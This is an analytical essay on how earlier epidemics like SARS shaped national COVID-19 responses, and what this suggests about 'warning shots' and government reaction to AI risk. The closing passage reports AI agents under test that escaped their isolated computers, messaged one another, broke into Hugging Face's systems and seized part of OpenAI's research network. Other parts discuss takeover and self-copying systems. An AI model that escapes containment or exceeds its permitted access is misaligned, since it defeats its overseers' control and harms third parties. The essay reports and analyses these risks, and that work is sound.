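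China had fixed the technical part of the problem by enabling hospitals to send reports faster, but local officials still had reasons to withhold bad news, and doctors still risked punishment for spreading it. Because the reform did not change these incentives, it could work well for routine diseases but fail for an alarming new one.

Mainland China's next steps also resembled those it took in 2003. Its strictness score rose above 85 after 23 January 2020, the highest of the places Chen and colleagues studied. China may have learned from SARS how to suppress an epidemic, but not how to admit that it had one.

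### Ontario's commission and its expired masks

Canada had the worst SARS epidemic outside Asia. A 78-year-old woman brought the virus home to Toronto from the Hotel Metropole and died. Her son then entered a hospital, where more than 100 people caught the disease. Strict precautions seemed to end the outbreak, and on 14 May 2003 WHO took Toronto off its list of affected areas. Hospitals relaxed their precautions while a few infections remained undetected, and another 79 people fell ill before the epidemic ended in June.

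The province of Ontario appointed a SARS Commission under a judge, Archie Campbell. The commission's central recommendation was the precautionary principle, that officials should take reasonable steps to protect people, above all health workers, without waiting for scientific certainty. The national government created the Public Health Agency of Canada. Ontario also stockpiled about 55 million N95 masks.

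By 2020, most of these masks had expired, and the province had destroyed them without buying enough replacements, so hospitals again ran short of protective equipment. The argument over precaution also came back, as unions and health officials disagreed about whether staff needed N95 masks for routine care of COVID-19 patients.

Ontario had local SARS deaths, an official investigation and a clear set of recommendations, all of which Britain and the United States lacked. But it had no incentive to keep paying for preparedness, because masks last only a few years and a government that replaces them gets no visible benefit until the next epidemic. Taiwan faced the same pressure and gave up almost half of its negative-pressure rooms, but a series of disease scares between 2004 and 2014 kept parts of its system in use.

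Canada's COVID-19 death rate was well below that of the United States, and Ontario's memories of SARS may have contributed. But the two countries also differ in their health systems and politics, so the comparison cannot show how much.

### New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand had one SARS case in 2003 and Australia had six, with no deaths in either country. Both had pandemic plans written for influenza. Yet both governments set out to exclude or eliminate COVID-19.

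New Zealand found its first case on 28 February 2020, more than five weeks after Taiwan. In late March it switched from slowing the virus to trying to eliminate it. A strict national lockdown began on 25 March, before anyone in the country had died of COVID-19. Summers, Kvalsvig and colleagues (2023), in *Improvements and Persisting Challenges in COVID-19 Response Compared with 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, credit this "highly effective elimination strategy" and border restrictions with keeping community spread minimal for 20 months. The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 had been far deadlier in New Zealand, but no one in office was old enough to remember it.

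Some of the same researchers had compared New Zealand with Taiwan in The Lancet Regional Health in 2020. They concluded that Taiwan's existing public health system allowed it to respond quickly and avoid the national lockdown that New Zealand needed.

Australia closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020, and several states closed their borders to one another. The country had to improvise hotel quarantine for returning residents. Infections that spread from hotels in Melbourne started a second wave, and the city spent more than three months in lockdown.

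These cases show that a country can keep a virus out without having suffered an earlier epidemic. Patel and Sridhar (2020), in *We should learn from the Asia–Pacific responses to COVID-19*, attribute the region's success largely to urgent action to eliminate transmission, a strategy open to countries with and without experience of SARS. Both countries also had advantages that are hard to copy. They are remote, could close their borders completely, and had several weeks to watch what happened in China, Taiwan and Italy. Experience with SARS seems to have enabled Taiwan to contain COVID-19 earlier and with less disruption.

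### How Britain read SARS

Britain also had time to watch other countries, but used it badly. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, can compel people to testify and hand over documents, and has produced an unusually full account of how a government prepared for a pandemic without having suffered a serious epidemic of its own.

Britain had few SARS cases and no deaths. Doctors investigated 368 suspected cases and confirmed one, although WHO's table lists four. British officials still drew many sensible conclusions. In June 2003 they held Exercise Shipshape, a simulation that pointed to the need for contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and a plan for care homes. A similar exercise in Northern Ireland that December showed that officials needed to discuss how to stop a virus from spreading as well as how to cope with it.

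In 2005 the Health Protection Agency, then responsible for infectious diseases in England, reported that basic measures such as tracing and isolation had controlled SARS abroad without a vaccine, a treatment or a rapid test. It also warned that Britain could not quickly add staff in a long outbreak. The government abolished the agency in 2013 and gave its work to a new body, Public Health England.

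SARS had a lasting influence on one part of British planning, though not a helpful one. Officials prepared for emergencies by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each type of risk. They wrote one for an influenza pandemic and another for any other new infectious disease, which they based on SARS. Hallett gives the assumed number of deaths in Britain:

| Year of assessment | Influenza pandemic | Other new infectious disease |
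|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

COVID-19 fit neither of the two. It was not influenza, and by June 2023 it had contributed to more than 225,000 deaths in Britain. British officials had learned from the small SARS epidemic to expect that outbreaks of new diseases would stay small.

The two scenarios also led to opposite plans. Officials assumed that contact tracing would control a small outbreak, but that a large one would spread whatever they did. The national influenza strategy of 2011 stated that it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus on arrival, and that healthy people should carry on with normal life as far as possible. Because tracing was part of the plan only for the scenario with 200 deaths, nobody planned to do it on the scale of a pandemic.

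Successive UK risk assessments mentioned a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for it repeatedly but received only interim plans written by individual health agencies. She was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry that planning for the wrong virus was a smaller error than assuming that a pandemic could not be stopped. He had an interest in blaming a strategy he had inherited, but his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, "half" agreed. New Zealand's response supports his argument, since the country also began with an influenza plan and changed course within weeks.

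In the officials' defence, experts across the Western world regarded influenza as the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit, testified that her staff lacked the capacity to develop many pandemic scenarios. Hallett agrees with two expert witnesses that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale. But she rejects the claim that the pandemic was unforeseeable, because SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. A third scenario, for a new disease that spread as widely as influenza, would have been a modest addition.

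### The exercise that asked about South Korea

British officials came close to learning from South Korea in February 2016, when they held Exercise Alice, a simulation of a large MERS outbreak in England. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts.

The participants asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak the year before. They discussed its quarantine of 17,000 people, its temperature checks at the border, and its use of hotels for isolation. They debated whether isolation should be compulsory and whether the law allowed it. The exercise ended with 12 actions, including a test for MERS that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

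The Department of Health was responsible for assigning these actions but did not assign them. Its most senior civil servant, Christopher Wormald, told the inquiry that some were partly carried out. The briefing on South Korea and the planning for quarantine were among the actions not completed. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that a better understanding of Asian responses might have led it to build testing systems earlier.

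Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger, with more than 950 people taking part in a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Ministers discussed the exercise the following February and asked for more work on measures to control transmission, but the organisers' conclusion does not appear in the record of the meeting. Officials then set up a board to improve readiness, again for influenza.

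After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Britain also prepared for small outbreaks of dangerous diseases. It opened four treatment centers for airborne infections, with two beds in each. Hallett regards this as a success. But eight beds were of little use in a pandemic, and nobody adequately considered what to do if such a disease spread widely.

These exercises exposed many of the weaknesses that mattered in 2020, but Britain had no one with the authority and the duty to make sure the government fixed them.

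Hallett sometimes oversimplifies the lesson from Asia. For example, she credits Taiwan with a rapid expansion of testing, but Taiwan did relatively few tests in 2020 and relied more on quarantine and contact tracing. Britain would have missed much of what worked if it had copied only Taiwan's testing capacity.

### February 2020

The inquiry's second report, Hallett's *Module 2 Report*, was published in November 2025 and covers the decisions the four governments of the UK took during the pandemic. It calls February 2020 "a lost month". By then, scientists advising the governments knew that China had many more serious cases than it had officially reported and that the virus had spread abroad. The governments still did not speed up their response.

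She gives several reasons. Britain could run few tests, so ministers could not tell how far the virus had spread. They also relied on what she calls "misleading assurances" that the country was well prepared. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* adds that the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland depended too much on the UK government to lead.

Britain's plans may therefore have been harmful as well as inadequate, because ministers thought they had a good plan and found out only in March that it did not suit COVID-19. A government that knows it has no plan may hurry to make one, as New Zealand's did.

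On 16 March the UK government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home. Hallett cites modelling that suggests a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48 percent, or about 23,000, by 1 July. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, including how people would have responded to an earlier order. The basic reasoning is sound, because infections were growing exponentially and each week of delay left many more people to infect others.

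Hallett, who does not recommend lockdowns, argues that the milder restrictions of 16 March might have shortened the lockdown or even made it unnecessary if the governments had introduced them when there were fewer cases. Taiwan took similar small steps early, but it also closed its border and quarantined arrivals.

The UK government delayed again in the autumn, which shows that even a recent catastrophe does not guarantee that a government will act early the next time. By then Britain had suffered one of the worst first waves in Europe, and it had better data and many more tests. England still imposed weak restrictions, and the UK government did not order a short lockdown in late September or early October, when Hallett thinks it might have worked. Scotland acted faster against local outbreaks and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

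In its reply to the second report, the UK Government (2026) acknowledged that there were many lessons to learn from mistakes and failures. The 2022 national risk assessment had already added broader pandemic scenarios.

### The United States

The United States had 27 SARS cases and no deaths. Its most recent shock before COVID-19 was Ebola, which reached the country in 2014 and caused widespread alarm despite very few cases. The White House set up an office for global health security and pandemic threats, but in 2018 the Trump administration dissolved it and moved its staff to other units.

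In February 2020 the US CDC sent laboratories a faulty test for the new virus, and the problem took weeks to fix. The country had excellent scientists, large agencies and the top preparedness ranking, but no shared experience of a respiratory epidemic getting out of control in its hospitals. Political conflict between the president, state governors and health agencies also slowed the response, and an earlier epidemic might not have prevented that.

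### Near misses and how people interpret them

The psychology of near misses may explain why SARS changed Taiwan but left Britain much as it was. Psychologists who study risk define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, did not.

Luck did play a part in 2003. Braden and colleagues describe a follow-up study of guests from Canada, Germany, England and the United States who had stayed at the Hotel Metropole at the same time as the infected doctor. Of these countries, only Canada had a large outbreak. If an English guest had carried the virus home undetected, London might have had an outbreak like Toronto's.

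People often fail to see such an escape as luck. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations learn from obvious failures but tend to count near misses as successes. Managers then feel safer, even if the statistical risk has not changed. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) applied the idea in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* to people deciding whether to protect themselves from a storm.

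The effect of a past event depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to protect themselves. The pattern held for household evacuations, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise.

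Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. She believes that how bad people imagine the consequences would be matters more than how likely they think the event is. People are more likely to interpret a near miss as vulnerable if it does some visible harm. This fits the history of SARS fairly well. Hospital staff in Taipei, Toronto and Hong Kong saw colleagues die, while British officials saw one confirmed patient who infected nobody.

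The research has limits as an explanation for what governments do, because it deals mainly with decisions by individuals. Dillon calls the way groups respond to near misses an open question. A ministry also keeps records and budgets that do not depend on anyone's feelings. Nor does the theory predict that every false alarm makes people careless. Dillon cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996, which found that South Carolina residents who had evacuated for the first, which missed them, were not much less willing to evacuate for the second.

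### Whether the 2009 pandemic taught complacency

In most countries, the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic came closer to testing national plans than SARS had, but it turned out to be mild. Britain recorded 457 deaths. Hallett concludes that the pandemic lulled the UK's governments "to some extent" into a false sense of security.

In an official review in 2010, Deirdre Hine called the UK's response to the 2009 flu pandemic "proportionate and effective", but warned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. Welsh officials noted that the pandemic had not fully tested their plans. Seven years after the pandemic, participants in Exercise Cygnus, a UK pandemic flu exercise, relied on their memories of 2009, when the pandemic had made few demands on them, instead of consulting the plans.

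After the mild pandemic of 2009, British officials still kept influenza at the top of the national risk register and assumed that it could kill 750,000 people. They mistakenly thought that such deaths were largely unavoidable, and the 2009 pandemic can at most have discouraged them from questioning this.

The 2009 flu pandemic was useful to Taiwan. In their 2024 review, Hsieh and colleagues count it, along with SARS, as the foundation of Taiwan's preparations for COVID-19. Taiwan's officials had already dealt with SARS, a more dangerous virus, so they were less likely to take a mild pandemic as proof that they were ready. But few people wanted a vaccine in 2009, which misled Taiwan into ordering too few doses in 2020.

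A mild outbreak therefore seems to reinforce what a government already believes. It gave Taiwan some practice in using a system built after a serious epidemic, but it made Britain's untested plans look adequate.

### Six conditions

These histories suggest six conditions under which an earlier event prepares a state for a later one. In the table, a country is evidence for a condition if it met the condition and responded well, or did not meet it and responded badly.

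| Condition | Countries that support it | Countries that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Felt harm.** The event killed people and disrupted life at home. | Met: Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, Vietnam, South Korea. Not met: Britain, United States. | China and Ontario suffered badly but lost part of the benefit; New Zealand and Australia did well without it. |
| **Clear cause.** People can see what went wrong and fix it. | Met: Taiwan, South Korea. Not met: China, which fixed the channel for reports but not the reasons to withhold them. | Ontario knew the cause and still let its masks expire. |
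| **Resemblance.** The next threat is similar enough for the same tools to work. | Met: Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, Vietnam, South Korea. Not met: Britain, which planned for influenza. | New Zealand and Australia also planned for influenza. |
| **An owner.** Some body has the duty and the money to keep the lesson alive. | Met: Taiwan, Hong Kong. Not met: Britain after Exercise Alice, Ontario's stockpile, the United States after 2018. | China had a national disease agency, but it did not raise an early public alarm. |
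| **Standing legal powers.** Officials can act without waiting for a new law. | Met: Taiwan, South Korea. | Britain had public health laws it could use quickly, but acted late. |
| **Repeated use.** Later alarms or exercises keep the system working. | Met: Taiwan. Not met: Ontario's stockpile. | Britain held many exercises. |

The harm a country suffered is the best-supported explanation for whether it learned, because South Korea gained little from a mild encounter with SARS and a great deal from a deadly one with MERS. But harm alone did not keep Ontario's masks usable or make officials in Wuhan speak up, so it seems to start reforms but not to maintain them. Reforms last only if someone is responsible for them, and the 12 neglected actions from Exercise Alice are the clearest example of reforms that lapsed because no one was.

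Legal powers have the weakest support. They let Taiwan and South Korea move quickly, but British ministers had enough power to act in February 2020 and did not see the need. Repeated use also helps less if nobody has to act on the results. Hallett recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a public report within three months and a plan of action within six. She also wants an independent body to advise on preparedness, which would place responsibility for the lessons outside any one ministry.

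How closely a new epidemic will resemble an earlier one is the hardest condition to judge in advance. COVID-19 was close enough to SARS for quarantine and contact tracing to work, but it spread before people felt ill. British officials made the opposite error to most. Their second scenario had the right family of virus, but they assumed that the next one would be as easy to contain as SARS.

The list is based on the same few countries that it explains, so it still needs to be tested on others. It also applies mainly to the first months of a pandemic, since Hong Kong met most of the conditions and still suffered badly in 2022.

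## Arguments from COVID-19 about how governments would respond to AI risk

Researchers who worry about AI began citing COVID-19 as evidence of how governments would respond to AI risk while the first wave was still spreading. They fear that companies will build AI systems that are more capable than humans and pursue goals nobody intended, which they call misalignment. At worst, people could permanently lose control of such a system. Governments could not learn from that disaster afterwards, so they would have to learn from a smaller disaster, which writers on AI risk call a warning shot, or act without having seen one.

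### Krakovna's argument from missed chances

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna set out the comparison in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. Krakovna used a definition of slow takeoff by Paul Christiano, another researcher, in which the world economy doubles in size over four years before it first doubles in a single year. (At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than 20 years.)

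Krakovna argued that a slow AI takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved. A slow takeoff could let people learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that they had a serious problem, but she said the world had the same chances before COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. Governments learned lessons from SARS but did not adapt them to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month of warning, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. In March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu".

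Taiwan did better on the first two counts. Its officials used procedures built for SARS against a virus that behaved differently, and they started on the day the news came out. Krakovna was writing about most of the world's institutions, so one exception does not refute her, but Taiwan's response shows that the warnings available in January 2020 were good enough to act on.

Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, agreed that governments could have handled COVID-19 better but doubted that AI would follow the same pattern. The pandemic brought new problems, such as a worldwide shortage of masks, but he expected the underlying causes of misalignment to change little as AI became more powerful. Krakovna answered that anyone who expected a respiratory pandemic could have predicted the shortage. Shah accepted that governments had also mishandled problems they already knew about, which weakened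 his objection.

Shah argued more convincingly that the roughly two months most institutions took to act on COVID-19, though too slow for a virus, would be quick if governments had several years to respond to AI. He admitted that AI might never produce the sense of crisis that made governments hurry in March 2020. Extra time may also allow more delay, since Britain had four years to complete the actions from Exercise Alice and left several unfinished.

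Shah also thought that people could prevent misaligned AI by not deploying it, while nobody can stop new viruses from appearing. Krakovna replied that governments can make pandemics less likely, for example by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah agreed, but said governments could not eliminate the risk.

Another commenter objected that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly, while the effects of gradual AI progress would be as obvious as cars on the street. Krakovna partly agreed, and suggested that the response in 2020 was most relevant to AI that advances over months, and the poor preparation before 2020 to AI that advances over years. But she did not expect visible progress to bring agreement. She thought that if every home had a robot, some people would worry more about AI, and others would say that their robot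 was not trying to take over the world.

Later interpretations of the pandemic were a little more hopeful. A commenter on Krakovna's post observed that governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, which suggests that they improve with practice, at least on familiar threats. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* argued that people should expect a middling response to any crisis. A reader objected that a middling response to AI might still be fatal.

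### Soares and the test of gain-of-function research

In early 2021 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, was advising people worried about AI to practise on biological risks. An obvious target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other pathogen in ways that can make it more contagious or more deadly. Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, judged that this effort had achieved "approximately nothing". His argument has four steps:

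1. COVID-19 was an enormous warning about biological risks, costing millions of lives and trillions of dollars.
2. Restricting gain-of-function research should be easy, because few scientists do it, governments often pay for it, and it has brought little benefit.
3. Governments still had not agreed to ban it.
4. Restricting AI would be much harder, because companies expect large profits from it and the danger is more abstract. A warning shot is therefore unlikely to be enough.

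*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that even a remote chance of a laboratory accident should have been enough to ban the riskiest work. Researchers still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and the argument does not assume that it did.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, found it most convincing to reply that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. COVID-19 is only one case. Other commenters suggested that governments had done fairly well at a harder task, slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb and could pressure their allies. Another commenter recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them",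 which is discouraging for AI because many companies and governments want it very much.

It is also unclear how seriously anyone tried to get a ban on gain-of-function research. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* says, from memory and with some uncertainty, that leading biosecurity experts had not focused on a ban because they saw easier ways to reduce the risk. If so, the lack of a ban by 2022 is weaker evidence about governments than Soares thought.

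In July 2026 the US government issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the National Institutes of Health (2026) called the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. It covers only federally supported research, and officials will look into rules for privately funded work. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research* reported that the administration also asked other countries to adopt similar restrictions.

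Soares was therefore too pessimistic about whether any government would act, but right that a global ban was far off. The policy came more than six years after the pandemic began and restricts public funding in only one country. It might have happened without COVID-19, since the United States had already paused funding for some of this research in 2014, though it later let the pause lapse.

### Companies, rivals and the chance of a useful warning

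Soares wrote about governments, but a warning shot might affect AI companies more. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, hoped one would change the behaviour of companies that already took the risk seriously. Shah expected it to lead to more research on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

Two commenters on Soares's post put rough numbers on these hopes. Thomas Larsen gave a warning shot less than a 10 percent chance. If one happened, he gave an 80 percent chance that developers would shift enough effort to safety, and a 70 percent chance that this would be sufficient. Multiplied together, his figures give a chance of less than 6 percent.

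Eli Lifland considered a warning shot much more likely, at 75 percent. He gave a 50 percent chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, a 35 percent chance that they would have the influence to carry it out, and a 5 percent chance that the plan would turn a disaster into a good outcome. Multiplying the four gives about 0.7 percent. Both estimates were quick guesses, but they show that how people respond to a warning shot may matter more than how likely one is.

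Competition could cancel out the effect of a warning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two developers in which a catastrophe costs both the same, whoever causes it. A simplified version shows the reasoning. Suppose that a developer who goes first has a probability *p* of succeeding safely and winning a prize *W*. If it fails, everyone suffers damage *D*. If its rival goes first, the rival succeeds safely with probability *q*, and the developer wins nothing. The advantage of going first is then:

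*pW* − (1 − *p*)*D* + (1 − *q*)*D* = *pW* + (*p* − *q*)*D*

If both developers are equally safe, the expected damage, *D*, does not affect the result, so a warning shot that makes everyone expect more damage gives neither a reason to wait. If each believes its own system is safer, a higher *D* makes both more eager to go first. The paper concludes that a warning shot would help only if it changed the rewards, for example by making developers pay for the harm they cause.

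This calculation compares going first with going second but leaves out a joint halt, in which neither developer builds the system and nobody suffers the damage. A higher *D* is a good reason to choose a joint halt, provided each side can check that the other has stopped too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to such a moratorium.

### Eight criteria, applied to SARS

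In 2026, AI governance researchers who favour halting advanced AI development proposed eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action. SARS in Taiwan is a useful test of these criteria because the outcome is known.

| Criterion | What it requires | SARS in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | The event is plausible. | Met, since it happened. |
| **Timely** | It comes early enough to prevent the larger disaster. | Met. Taiwan had more than 16 years before COVID-19. |
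| **Visceral** | It makes a strong impression. | Met. Hospital staff died, and the authorities sealed more than 1,000 people inside Hoping Hospital. |
| **Sudden** | The harm comes within a short time. | Met. Hoping closed six days after doctors first suspected SARS in its laundry worker. |
| **Unexpected** | It contradicts what people believed. | Met. Officials thought they had the disease under control. |
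| **Attributed** | People blame the right cause. | Mostly met. Everyone blamed SARS, but the source of some hospital outbreaks remained unknown. |
| **Backlash** | People turn against the activity behind the danger. | Not met. People mainly wanted better defences. |
| **Response available** | Advocates have a workable policy ready. | Partly met. Taiwan CDC existed, but the new law and command center did not. |

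SARS did not cause a backlash, but Taiwan became much better prepared after it. The framework requires backlash because its proponents want governments to restrain AI development and worry that spending on defence would replace restraint. Defence is most of the remedy for an infectious disease. Anyone who thinks the same is true of AI can drop the backlash criterion, and will then be more optimistic about warning shots.

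The criteria also fail to distinguish Taiwan from Ontario, where an equally shocking epidemic led to preparations that later lapsed.

By 2020 Taiwan had a response available in the laws it had passed after SARS. The Middle East Institute quotes a Taiwanese official in Washington as saying that the country had also learned to be "hypersensitive to reports of mysterious illnesses". Taiwan CDC's response to the post on PTT supports this claim.

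The 2026 researchers were less hopeful when they applied the criteria to possible AI disasters:

- **A pandemic that someone creates with AI's help** would shock people, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved. Companies could also argue that the world needed more AI to develop treatments.
- **Military AI** spreads gradually, so there may be no single moment of alarm, and an army that benefits from it will probably want more.
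- **A cyberattack on essential services** could disrupt daily life, as an attack on an American fuel pipeline company did in 2021. But people already expect such attacks and might respond by buying AI for defence.

They concluded that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, and that governments should not wait for one.

*Will there be warning shots?* adds that a system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any warning would therefore come from a weaker system, and companies could blame the incident on that weakness. Other writers think clumsy attempts are plausible, because AI is very good at some tasks and bad at others, and because a system that expects its developers to replace it soon might act before it is ready.

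The supplement also argues that AI developers would probably not learn enough from a failure. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes and redesign the spacecraft because they understood its parts. According to the supplement, AI developers mostly retrain a misbehaving system without finding out what went wrong inside it. Taiwan's position after SARS was more like NASA's, because scientists had identified the virus within months and investigators could often trace how it had spread through a hospital.

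### Which disasters led to treaties

Taiwan could rewrite its epidemic law without another country's consent. Countries that want to restrict AI everywhere would need an international agreement, so disasters that led to treaties may be a better guide than Taiwan's experience.

| Event | International result | What helped or got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Voluntary safety reviews, no treaty | The accident did no damage outside the United States. |
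| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A UN body had prepared the ground, and industry had substitutes for the harmful chemicals. |
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months | Fallout crossed borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could draft the texts. |
| SARS, 2003 | Revised International Health Regulations, 2005 | WHO already had regulations to revise. |
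| COVID-19 | Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Countries disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. |

A historical study covering these cases identifies five conditions that made agreement more likely: an existing institution with expertise, a clear cause, harm in several countries, roughly aligned government interests, and a ready solution. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA in 1986, so the Cold War rivals already had a place to negotiate. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan, which suggests that severity alone is not enough.

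The study treats SARS as a limited success because the 2005 regulations strengthened countries' duty to report outbreaks but stayed within an existing framework. This somewhat understates the regulations' importance, since they are legally binding. SARS sped up a revision that had already begun, but the revised regulations did not stop officials in Wuhan from withholding information in 2019.

Progress since COVID-19 has been slow. WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, without the United States. As of November 2026, members were still negotiating an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and medicines that companies develop from them. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target for finishing it, more than seven years after the virus appeared.

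AI does poorly on most of the five conditions. Investigators might struggle to tell whether an AI system, its developer or a user caused a disaster. No agency has the technical knowledge and standing that the IAEA had in 1986, and the leading countries are competing. However, the study covers only a few famous cases, and its conditions overlap.

It also found that a smaller event can make a later agreement easier to reach. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and after Chernobyl the industry used it as the model for a worldwide association. Some people are already preparing for AI in a similar way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, where Soares also works, proposes terms for halting dangerous advances while people keep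 access to current, safe AI.

### Whether leaders need a disaster at all

Some advocates of strict limits on AI believe that leaders can act without a warning shot. They argue that politicians in the past could usually wait for a disaster before acting because their own lives were not in danger, but that a single AI failure could kill everyone, including politicians, and there might be no smaller failure first. Leaders who understood this would take AI as seriously as a possible war. The main precedent these advocates cite is nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had exploded one.

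The precedent can also support the opposite conclusion. One reader of Soares's post pointed out that governments did listen to physicists, but responded by racing to build the bomb. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union had both seen Hiroshima and professed to want complete nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on the details. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), some scholars contrast the united reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima with today's lack of agreement about AI.

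The events of 2023 are better evidence that warnings can be enough without a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts how AI experts publicly warned of human extinction, 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. But *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that within two years both institutes had new names and the international summit had replaced "safety" in its title with "action". It argues that major changes to global institutions require a crisis. Expert warnings may therefore be enough to create institutions, but not to keep them focused on their original purpose.

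Taiwan's response to COVID-19 supports the idea that leaders can treat an unfamiliar danger as a matter of security. Research published by Brookings, an American think tank, credits the early decision to do so with helping to mobilise the whole country. However, Taiwan's leaders had already been through SARS. New Zealand is a better example of acting without such experience, but it had seen the virus overwhelm hospitals in Italy before it locked down. With AI, countries might not get to see the harm elsewhere before they have to act.

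### Taiwan's border and the least careful developer

Taiwan's response is good evidence that governments can learn from a warning, but Taiwan mainly learned how to protect itself. Infected travellers had to pass its border, where officials could quarantine them, so Taiwan could succeed in 2020 even while Italy and the United States were failing.

Similar preparation could help with some dangers from AI. If criminals use AI to attack computer networks, a country with secure systems, good backups and officials who investigate odd reports will probably suffer less than its neighbours. It could improve these defences after a bad attack, much as Taiwan improved its hospitals after SARS.

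National defences would be far less useful against an AI system that could copy itself across the internet and outwit the people trying to stop it. If such a system is possible, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer, wherever it is, just as it depends on the least careful laboratory when an escaped virus could start a pandemic. Soares's comparison with gain-of-function research therefore fits this danger better than a comparison with Taiwan's border control, because countries would have to stop both an escaped virus and such an AI system at the source.

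A single well-prepared state could still help the rest of the world. Only a few countries control essential steps in making advanced computer chips, so these countries could limit what anyone builds with the chips, at least for a while. Taiwan is one of them, because the chip maker TSMC manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips. A country with leading AI companies could do even more by regulating them. A prepared state could also warn others, though Taiwan's e-mail to WHO had little effect.

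Taiwan's border protected it only temporarily, but this was valuable because vaccines arrived in the meantime. Delaying a dangerous AI system would be as valuable only if researchers used the time to learn how to make it safe and no one elsewhere built it first.

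## Whether the AI incidents of 2026 have worked as SARS did

In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Of the AI incidents so far, the break-in is the most likely to change institutions the way SARS changed Taiwan's.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that it had caught an attack by an autonomous AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little human direction. The company had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were behind the attack.

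OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of how well several models could hack. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated computer, but the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They entered Hugging Face's systems and later took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. No human directed any of this. The tests ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products.

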